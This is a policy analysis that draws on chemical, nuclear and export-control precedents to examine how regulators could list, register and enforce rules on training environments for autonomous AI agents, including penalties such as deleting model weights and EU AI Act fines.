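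Members have changed the schedules this way only once, after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England.

| Date | Step | Months since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| October 2018 | The US, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 | 7 |
| 14 January 2019 | Executive Council agrees | 10 |
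| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 13 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts the change | 21 |
| 7 June 2020 | Change takes effect | 27 |

The Council's agreement was the first to any change in Schedule 1 since 1997 (Sanders-Zakre, 2019). By then the agent had killed a bystander, Dawn Sturgess, who sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle, fell ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later (Costanzi and Koblentz, *Updating the CWC*, 2020).

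Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, put forward a rival list with five groups of chemicals. The OPCW's staff judged that the fifth group didn't meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April, Russia objected to the Council's decision on the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the one on the Russian proposal (CBW Events, 2019). Russia later suggested changes to its fifth group, and the United States and Britain welcomed the changes. The conference then adopted both proposals on the same day (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019). Together they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical.

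The objections delayed the Western proposal by about eight months, since it could otherwise have taken effect in October 2019. That is a fairly short delay for a dispute between a suspected culprit and its accusers. It may have helped that Russia had no veto and could have lost a vote. National law caused further delays in some countries. India's Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilizers (2020) put the new entries into Indian law from 7 June 2020, but they came into force for Canada, one of the countries that had proposed the change, only in February 2021, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021).

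The 27-month delay mattered less than it might have, because the general purpose criterion already made the contents of the perfume bottle a chemical weapon. The listing added duties to declare the chemicals and accept inspections, which the OPCW (2020) set out in a guidance note. The new entries were also incomplete. In August 2020, about ten weeks after they took effect, Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok agent that the entries apparently don't cover. The schedules don't seem to have changed since.

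### The Protocol's annexes

In principle, the IAEA can change its lists much faster. Under Article 16 of the Model Additional Protocol, the agency's board can amend both annexes on the advice of an expert working group, and the change takes effect four months later. When Mayhew reviewed the annexes in 2022, the board had never used this power or set up the working group, and the text was the same as in 1997. The annexes appear not to have changed since.

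The nearest attempt came in 2005, when the board created an advisory committee on strengthening safeguards and gave it two years. The committee met six times and considered many proposals, including one to update the annexes, but didn't agree on any recommendations. Mayhew reports that most observers saw the process as political rather than technical.

Meanwhile the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose list the negotiators had copied for Annex II, went on revising its own version. Mayhew's examples show how the 1997 text has aged:

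- The entry on reactor coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has since changed. It doesn't mention the circulators that move gas through gas-cooled reactors, although engineers were working on eight advanced designs of that type.
- The section on reprocessing spent fuel centres on the commonest method, Purex. It omits the electrorefiners that newer methods use.
- The entry on complete reactors exempts any that can make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. A reactor running on thorium makes uranium-233 instead, which can also fuel a bomb.

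All three entries depend on a detail that suited the technology of the time. An entry for training environments that counted steps per attempt would have the same weakness. But Mayhew identifies no cases in which a gap in the lists helped a state hide a weapons programme. An outdated annex also does limited harm to the IAEA, which can fall back on its inspections and material accounts, but it would do more harm to a regime that relied on its list alone.

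### Wassenaar without consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement revises its lists every year. Experts from the member states discuss proposals for several months, and the members adopt changes at a meeting in December. Annual revision should make this the most responsive of the three procedures, but every member, including Russia, has to agree to each change. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the members have agreed on few substantial changes.

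Several governments have responded by adopting the blocked controls separately, with similar wording. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for quantum computers, some chip-making equipment and other items that the Wassenaar lists didn't cover. It waived the requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave other countries a reason to adopt them too. The European Commission added many of the same technologies to the EU's list in September 2025.

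This approach is quicker than waiting for Russia, and it keeps most of the important suppliers together, but exporters now have to follow several lists that don't match exactly. It also doesn't cover sellers outside the group, who could make a spreadsheet clone much more easily than a quantum computer.

### American limits on computers

A numerical threshold can also go out of date without a change in wording. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters to a group of countries that included China, India and Russia needed a licence for computers above the following limits.

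| Announced or in force | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Officials kept raising it because ordinary products kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement claiming that the US government classed its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a weapon. Congress slowed the process by requiring 180 days' notice before some increases. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

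A regulator who required declarations for tasks of more than 100 steps would face similar pressure. Jerry Wu thinks Halluminate's environments must double in complexity about every seven months. If the length of a typical task grew at that rate, it would increase about 14-fold in 27 months. A limit meant to catch only unusually long tasks would soon apply to nearly all tasks.

Raising the limit made sense for computers, because a machine that anyone can buy in a shop gives an army no advantage and can't realistically be controlled. It makes less sense for tasks, because a model that can keep a firm's books for a week is just as autonomous when every developer has one. The regulator might do better to keep the definition fixed and raise only the volume of training that triggers a declaration or an inspection.

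### New versions and new formats

Training environments change much faster than computers did. Prime Intellect's *verifiers* is a widely used software library for building them. Brown's *verifiers 0.4.1* (2026) lists 20 numbered releases between June 2025 and November 2026, about one every 27 days. In the three weeks after the last one, the developers posted more than 70 test builds. Most of the releases were probably minor, and a new release doesn't mean that a task has changed, but a hash of the whole package would change every time.

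Some of the changes were substantial. In 2025 *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, described an environment in this library as an installable package containing a dataset of tasks, a method that runs the model through an attempt, and a set of scoring functions. In July 2026 Prime Intellect rewrote the library and moved the code that runs attempts from the task set to the harness. According to its *verifiers v1*, the old code is frozen and the company intends to remove it. After version 1.0.0, old environments will run only for users who install an earlier version of the library.

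If a regulator had copied the 2025 description into a law, a developer who downloaded a task set in the new format could have argued that it contained no method for running attempts and so wasn't an environment. A court might not have accepted this, but developers could have made the argument within a year of the law's drafting.

The supply of tasks is growing as well. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reports that outside contributors supplied more than 400 environments and tests in two months, for payments starting at $100. Software tasks don't need many contributors, because a program can mine them from public code. It finds a past bug fix that came with tests and restores the code to its state before the fix. The model must then make the failing tests pass. SWE-rebench, whose second version is in Prime Intellect's collection, automates this process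 so that tasks can be added as programmers fix new bugs. Senghaas and colleagues had prepared more than 20,000 container images for such tasks in 2025, and Prime Intellect was hosting about 135,000 images by July 2026.

### Environments written by programs

Other developers write programs that generate tasks instead of collecting them. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, built 400 environments by hand, each of which can produce an unlimited number of problems. One gives the model a list of numbers to sort and checks the answer with an ordinary sorting program. A difficulty setting controls the length of the list. Once the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the environment moves on to longer lists, with no fixed upper limit.

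Most of these are puzzles that the model answers in a single response, so they wouldn't be enough to train an agent. But they show a problem with declaring tasks in advance. The developer can't report the number of tasks or their greatest length before training, because both depend on how well the model does. It could report the program and promise a maximum difficulty, which an inspector could later check against the logs.

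Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, applied a similar idea to agents. Their system, built at Alibaba, starts with a mathematical problem and turns it into an environment, in this order:

1. A program draws the numbers for a problem, such as the demand for each product in a shop, the storage space and the cost of placing an order.
2. An ordinary solver calculates the best possible profit, and also the profit from a simple default strategy.
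3. A language model receives the numbers and a passage from a real document, and writes a scenario, a database and at least ten tools around them.
4. The system runs the result and rejects it if it doesn't work or doesn't match the solution.

The model in training is given only the scenario and the tools, so it has to use the tools to find out the demand. Its score is the amount it earns above the default strategy, divided by the amount the best strategy earns above the default. If the default earns $200, the best strategy earns $1,000 and the model earns $760, the score is (760 − 200) / (1,000 − 200) = 0.7.

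Shen and colleagues generated 3,300 environments for one to three cents each. The total was at most about $100, less than vendors usually charge for a single task, though this excludes the work of writing the solvers and the rest of the system. Training on the environments raised the average score of a 35-billion-parameter Alibaba model from 0.204 to 0.815 across five kinds of problem.

The most important result for a list is that the training carried over to longer work. Attempts in the generated environments averaged about 60 turns. Shen and colleagues then had the trained model run a simulated online business for a year, which took between 1,147 and 1,825 turns. Its average final balance was 3.4 times that of the untrained model. An entry for environments with more than 100 steps could easily have missed the training that caused this improvement. The evidence is limited, since there were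 only five runs of each model and some of the same researchers had designed the simulation. The untrained model had also finished four of its five runs without going bankrupt, so the training improved an existing ability.

### How much of a list survives

Nobody has published a measurement of how quickly developers replace their environments. If a tenth of those in use disappear each month and are replaced by new ones, the share of a list still in use after t months is 0.9^t. Half the list is out of use after about six and a half months. About 15% is still in use after 18 months, and about 6% after 27 months, the time from the Salisbury attack to the new chemical entries.

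| Assumed replacement each month | Still in use after 12 months | After 18 months | After 27 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 70% | 58% |
| 5% | 54% | 40% | 25% |
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 6% |

The monthly rate of a tenth is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 2% a month, even a slow procedure would leave a list that was more than half current. The table also assumes that the total number of environments stays the same. If it doubled in 18 months, the list would cover about 7.5% of the environments in use, not 15%.

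These figures apply to lists that identify particular environments by name or hash. A description can still apply after every existing environment has been replaced, just as the entry for sarin's family would cover a new member made tomorrow. The figures are therefore a strong argument against listing individual environments through an international procedure, but a much weaker one against regulating environments in general.

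### Descriptions and who may change them

Generic descriptions are therefore the obvious remedy, but they last longer if they describe what an item does than if they refer to a standard, a file format or a number. A description such as "software that scores a model's actions so that the scores can be used to train it" would have covered both the old and new versions of *verifiers*. It would also cover a great deal of harmless software, so the regulator would still need thresholds, and someone would have to keep them up to date.

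A technical body could update the list without reopening the treaty or law. The IAEA's board shows that giving a body this power isn't enough if its members treat each change as a political bargain. Two features of the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure would help. Silence counts as agreement, so a change doesn't need active support, and a two-thirds majority can settle a dispute. But changing rules quickly raises the risk of mistakes, and developers need some notice. The body could move thresholds within a range set by law, while changes to the definition would go back to the legislature.

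Expiry dates would keep old entries from piling up. The US Commerce Department can similarly control exports of a new item for a year at a time while it seeks agreement with other countries. In January 2020 it used this power on software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, and it later renewed the control. The control was quick to adopt but very narrow, covering only programs that met four conditions, including having a graphical interface for picking out the objects. A developer could have avoided it by having users type commands instead.

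Whether entries should expire by default also depends on who must agree to renew them. If the Wassenaar lists lapsed every two years unless all members renewed them, Russia alone could end them by not agreeing. An entry should lapse by default only where a majority can renew it. Some entries shouldn't lapse at all, because an environment that teaches a model to design a pathogen doesn't become safe when newer environments appear.

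### Generators and registration

Listing generators would reduce the number of things to track. A developer using Shen and colleagues' system would declare one program, the kinds of problem it can draw and the longest attempt it allows, instead of 3,300 environments.

It is hard to decide what counts as the generator. In Shen and colleagues' system, a language model writes the scenario and tools, and the 35-billion-parameter model they later trained could already do this job. Any capable language model is partly a generator, and a list of them all would be useless. It would be better to declare the parts written for the purpose, such as the solvers and the program that checks the results. These are easy to identify in this system, but a developer who asked a chatbot for 500 bookkeeping tasks would have no such parts to declare.

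Registration before use avoids most of these problems, because developers keep the list up to date themselves. The regulator would publish a general description, and any developer whose training fit it would submit the hashes and a short summary before the first run. The Convention already works this way for riot control agents, and members must update their declarations within 30 days of any change. Even if a tenth of environments were replaced each month, a register with a 30-day limit would be about 90% current.

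The limit would have to be shorter for training, since Prime Intellect's run took two days. A shorter limit is practical if registering means sending a hash and a few lines of text, which a program could do automatically whenever a new task set was loaded, but not if a person has to approve each entry. When contributors had supplied Prime Intellect with more than 400 environments and tests, the company counted only about 80 reviewed implementations. A regulator would fall behind even faster, so it should let training begin on registration and review a sample afterwards, with the power to stop a run that doesn't match its description.

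## What followed when the rules were broken

A regulator that could stop a training run would be more powerful than the OPCW or the IAEA. Their inspectors can report that a state has broken its obligations, but committees of governments decide how to respond. National courts deal with the people and companies involved.

### From a finding to a penalty

At the OPCW, the staff collect the facts and the 41-member Executive Council considers them. If the Council sees a breach, it asks the state to correct it by a set date. If the state misses that date, Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the conference of all members, on the Council's recommendation, to suspend the state's rights under the treaty until it complies. If a breach could seriously damage the treaty's aims, the conference may also recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions. The conference must bring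 the most serious cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

The Council needs a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, so no state has a veto. According to *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019), it's less clear who has the final say on whether a state has broken the rules. Trapp advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked at the OPCW for 13 years. Some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide.

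Members didn't use Article XII until 2021. Before that, they relied on reminders, advice and agreed deadlines. The United States filed no declaration for its chemical industry in the first few years because it was slow to pass the necessary law. When the two states with the largest stocks were about to miss the final deadline for destroying them, members briefly discussed using Article XII but decided it would be counterproductive. Trapp thinks this cooperative approach worked reasonably well, if slowly. It would also be a sensible way to treat a small AI developer that files a late or muddled form.

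Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure for breaches. Inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes it to the 35-member board. The board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's technical help and suspend the state's membership rights. The Statute has no deadline for the report to the Security Council, and the board has treated finding a breach and referring it as separate decisions.

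The Wassenaar Arrangement has no such procedure, so punishment depends entirely on national law. In the United States, someone who deliberately breaks export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the sale, and the government can bar a company from exporting. These penalties also apply to software. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

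Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must also make its bans part of their own criminal law. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, guidance from a London non-profit that works on verification, recommends that states license transfers of scheduled chemicals and prosecute offenders. In Britain and the United States, making a chemical weapon can lead to life imprisonment. The penalties for obstructing oversight are much lighter. In 1998, Congress set a maximum civil fine of $25,000 for refusing an inspection and $5,000 for failing to file a required report. A $5,000 fine would be less than the cost of Prime Intellect's two-day training run, so it wouldn't deter a developer who wanted to keep a run secret.

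Severe penalties can fall on minor conduct when an offence is broadly defined. American prosecutors used the 1998 law against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who had smeared irritating chemicals on the car, letterbox and door handle of her husband's lover. The victim's worst injury was a minor burn on her thumb. The general purpose criterion covered what Bond did, but in 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it didn't believe Congress had meant the law to reach a local crime like hers. A criminal ban on environments held "for training autonomous agents" could lead to similar prosecutions of students.

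### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention in October 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by a common estimate. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, had negotiated a way to avoid them. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country for destruction in June 2014.

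Syria's declaration was incomplete. The OPCW sent a team to look for gaps, and by 2021 Syria had amended the declaration at least 17 times. According to Trapp, the team made less progress as the Syrian authorities became less cooperative.

Meanwhile the attacks continued. A joint panel of the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several of them, including a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Part of its evidence was that the sarin contained the same impurities as a precursor from Syria's declared stock, which laboratories had been able to analyse. Russia vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate later that year. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify those responsible, although some members argued that this amounted to amending the treaty.

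In April 2020 the new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites involved, but Syria did not. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time it had done this to any member. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the suspension as largely symbolic, though it was a political signal. In November 2023 the conference recommended that members restrict exports of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria.

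There is little sign that any of this changed the government's behaviour. Cooperation improved after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. OPCW inspectors returned in March 2025, and the new authorities have since given them more than 100,000 pages of documents, witnesses to interview and access to sites that had been closed to them. In May 2026 they found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets.

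On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), a report from the Syrian state news agency. The Council also approved a plan to destroy some of the weapons north of Damascus, according to *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Naharnet, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In the latest report, on 24 November, the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) said that earlier that month OPCW staff had found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

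A shortage of money may now slow the OPCW's work in Syria. In October its director-general warned of possible cuts to missions there, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Nineteen members voted in favour, three (China, Russia and Burkina Faso) against, and 11 abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The finding concerned undeclared sites where inspectors had found traces of uranium. According to a later IAEA resolution, Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully with questions about these sites.

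Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to an IAEA report, the suspension was to last until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

The strongest formal penalty came from a different agreement. In 2015 Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council had lifted its sanctions on an unusual condition. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. They had to act then because the mechanism was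 due to expire in October. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned at the end of September, although Russia and China disputed their legality.

The sanctions didn't bring the inspectors back. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement after the board passed another critical resolution in November, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear sites. In June the board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it.

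On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It was the first report on Iran in 20 years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The previous report, in 2006, led to a series of sanctions. Action is unlikely this time because Russia and China oppose the referral, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

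Inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant in September but have had no access to other facilities, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). The IAEA therefore can't conclude that Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material. Asharq Al-Awsat reported on 18 November that Iran's deputy foreign minister had ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's other conditions were met. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran again and accused it of "stonewalling".

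Iran blames the attacks for the loss of access, and a spokesman told state television that the bombing caused what the board called non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). That is a reasonable explanation for the buildings that were bombed, and the IAEA accepts that the situation is unprecedented. But the bombing doesn't explain the original finding, which came before the attacks, or why Iran hasn't reported what happened to its uranium.

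Before the strikes, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% at 440.9 kg. This contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 of the agency's significant quantities. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the stock is still at one site but doesn't know how much of the rest survived. The bombing may have set back Iran's programme, but it also left inspectors without an accurate figure for the stock, which they had known to the nearest 100 grams.

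### Evidence, agreement and time

In both cases the inspectors had physical evidence that didn't depend on the accused government's word, but governments with an interest in the case still attacked the findings. Trapp warns that when the OPCW improvises an investigation instead of using the treaty's procedures, nobody has agreed on the standard of proof in advance and the conclusions are easier to challenge. An AI regulator should decide before its first case what would count as proof of undeclared training, such as logged actions that a saved checkpoint would almost never have chosen.

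Enforcement depended most on agreement among powerful states. Syria gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material when the United States and Russia both wanted it to, but the Security Council could do little once they disagreed. The IAEA also couldn't overcome North Korea's refusal to cooperate in 1993 or Syria's over the Dair Alzour site. A national AI regulator would avoid this problem with companies in its own country, but a treaty would face it because the United States and China have Security Council vetoes and are home to most of the leading AI developers.

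The sanctions clause in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the best idea to borrow. States agreed on the penalty while they were still on good terms, and stopping it required a vote. Under an AI treaty, if a developer refused to hand over its logs, an order to take the model offline could likewise apply automatically unless a majority of members voted to lift it. Such an order would sometimes be wrong, and hospitals or banks might be using the model, so the treaty would need to require a review within days.

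Time is the hardest condition for training environments to meet, because the penalties took far longer than a training run.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Ltamenah | Suspension of Syria's voting rights | 49 months |
| Board's finding against Iran | Report to the Security Council | 15 months |
| European complaint about Iran | Return of UN sanctions | 30 days |
| Diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | Finished bomb parts | 7 to 10 days |
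| Start of Prime Intellect's run | Trained agent | 2 days |

By this measure, nuclear inspectors also have too little time to get a penalty in place before the breach is complete. They rely on detecting a diversion early and on the state's fear of what would follow. In chemical cases, though, even a very late penalty can still be useful. Syria destroyed 42 bombs under OPCW supervision in August 2026. They had stayed hidden until after Assad fell, but destroying them still removed a danger.

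### Deleting the environment is not enough

Suppose an inspector finds that a developer secretly trained a model on 5,000 week-long bookkeeping tasks. If the regulator has the tasks deleted, the model will still be just as good at bookkeeping, because training has already changed its weights. An effective remedy would have to apply to the model itself.

The simplest remedy is to delete the weights, and there is a precedent. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete the facial-recognition models it had built with customers' photos, along with some of the photos. A less drastic remedy is to go back to a checkpoint saved before the secret training, but the developer would then also lose any later work on the model, including training it had properly declared.

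Developers would probably prefer to train the skill back out of the model, a technique known as unlearning. It would be cheaper, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it. Researchers who have made models forget facts have often found that a little further training brings the facts back. There is less evidence about skills like bookkeeping, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether a model had lost the skill or merely stopped showing it.

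An order would also have to cover other files and models that preserve the results of the training. Because labs reuse the logs of old training runs, a developer could delete the 5,000 tasks and the model, then train a new model on the saved attempts. It could also have used the first model's answers to train a second one. The order should therefore list the tasks, the program that generated them, every checkpoint made since the secret training began, the saved attempts, and any model trained on those attempts or on the first model's answers.

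The regulator should take a sealed copy of the tasks and the model before anything is deleted. Investigators could link the sarin at Khan Shaykhun to Syria's stock only because they knew what was in that stock. With the copy, a regulator could test whether a suspicious new model came from the same source. The copy would itself be dangerous, so the regulator would need to guard it at least as well as the developer had.

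Even complete deletion can be a light punishment, because a developer with a similar set of tasks and a public model could repeat a run like Prime Intellect's in two days for less than $6,000. The regulator would therefore have to keep checking the developer's computing records and logs for a year or more, much as nuclear inspectors continue to check a state that has misled them. For a large model that took months to train, deletion would be a heavy penalty and probably a good deterrent.

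If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the regulator can have it switched off in an afternoon and prevent further harm from the breach, but no order can recall the copies people will already have if the developer has published the weights. An early order forbidding publication during an investigation would therefore be more useful than a large fine two years later.

### Fines for AI developers

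The EU has the most developed penalties. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one above €500 million in turnover, so a company with €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them.

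Article 101 also covers a provider that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or refuses to let the Commission evaluate its model. This is useful for undeclared environments because the regulator needs to show only that the company refused or misled it, not what the training was for. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, which comes closer to remedying the training itself.

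The Commission made its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), one group of requests concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a report by the Swiss news agency AWP. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December, says the requests were not so simple to deal with, despite being titled "Simple request for information". If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It doesn't appear to have fined anyone under Article 101 so far.

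Outright bans carry higher fines. On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A ban on autonomous agents would presumably fall in the same category. California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, allows up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that amount in about 26 minutes.

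Small developers may escape the EU's fines for a different reason. Article 101 applies to providers of general-purpose models, and under the Commission's guidelines a company that spends two days turning another developer's model into an agent usually doesn't count as a provider.
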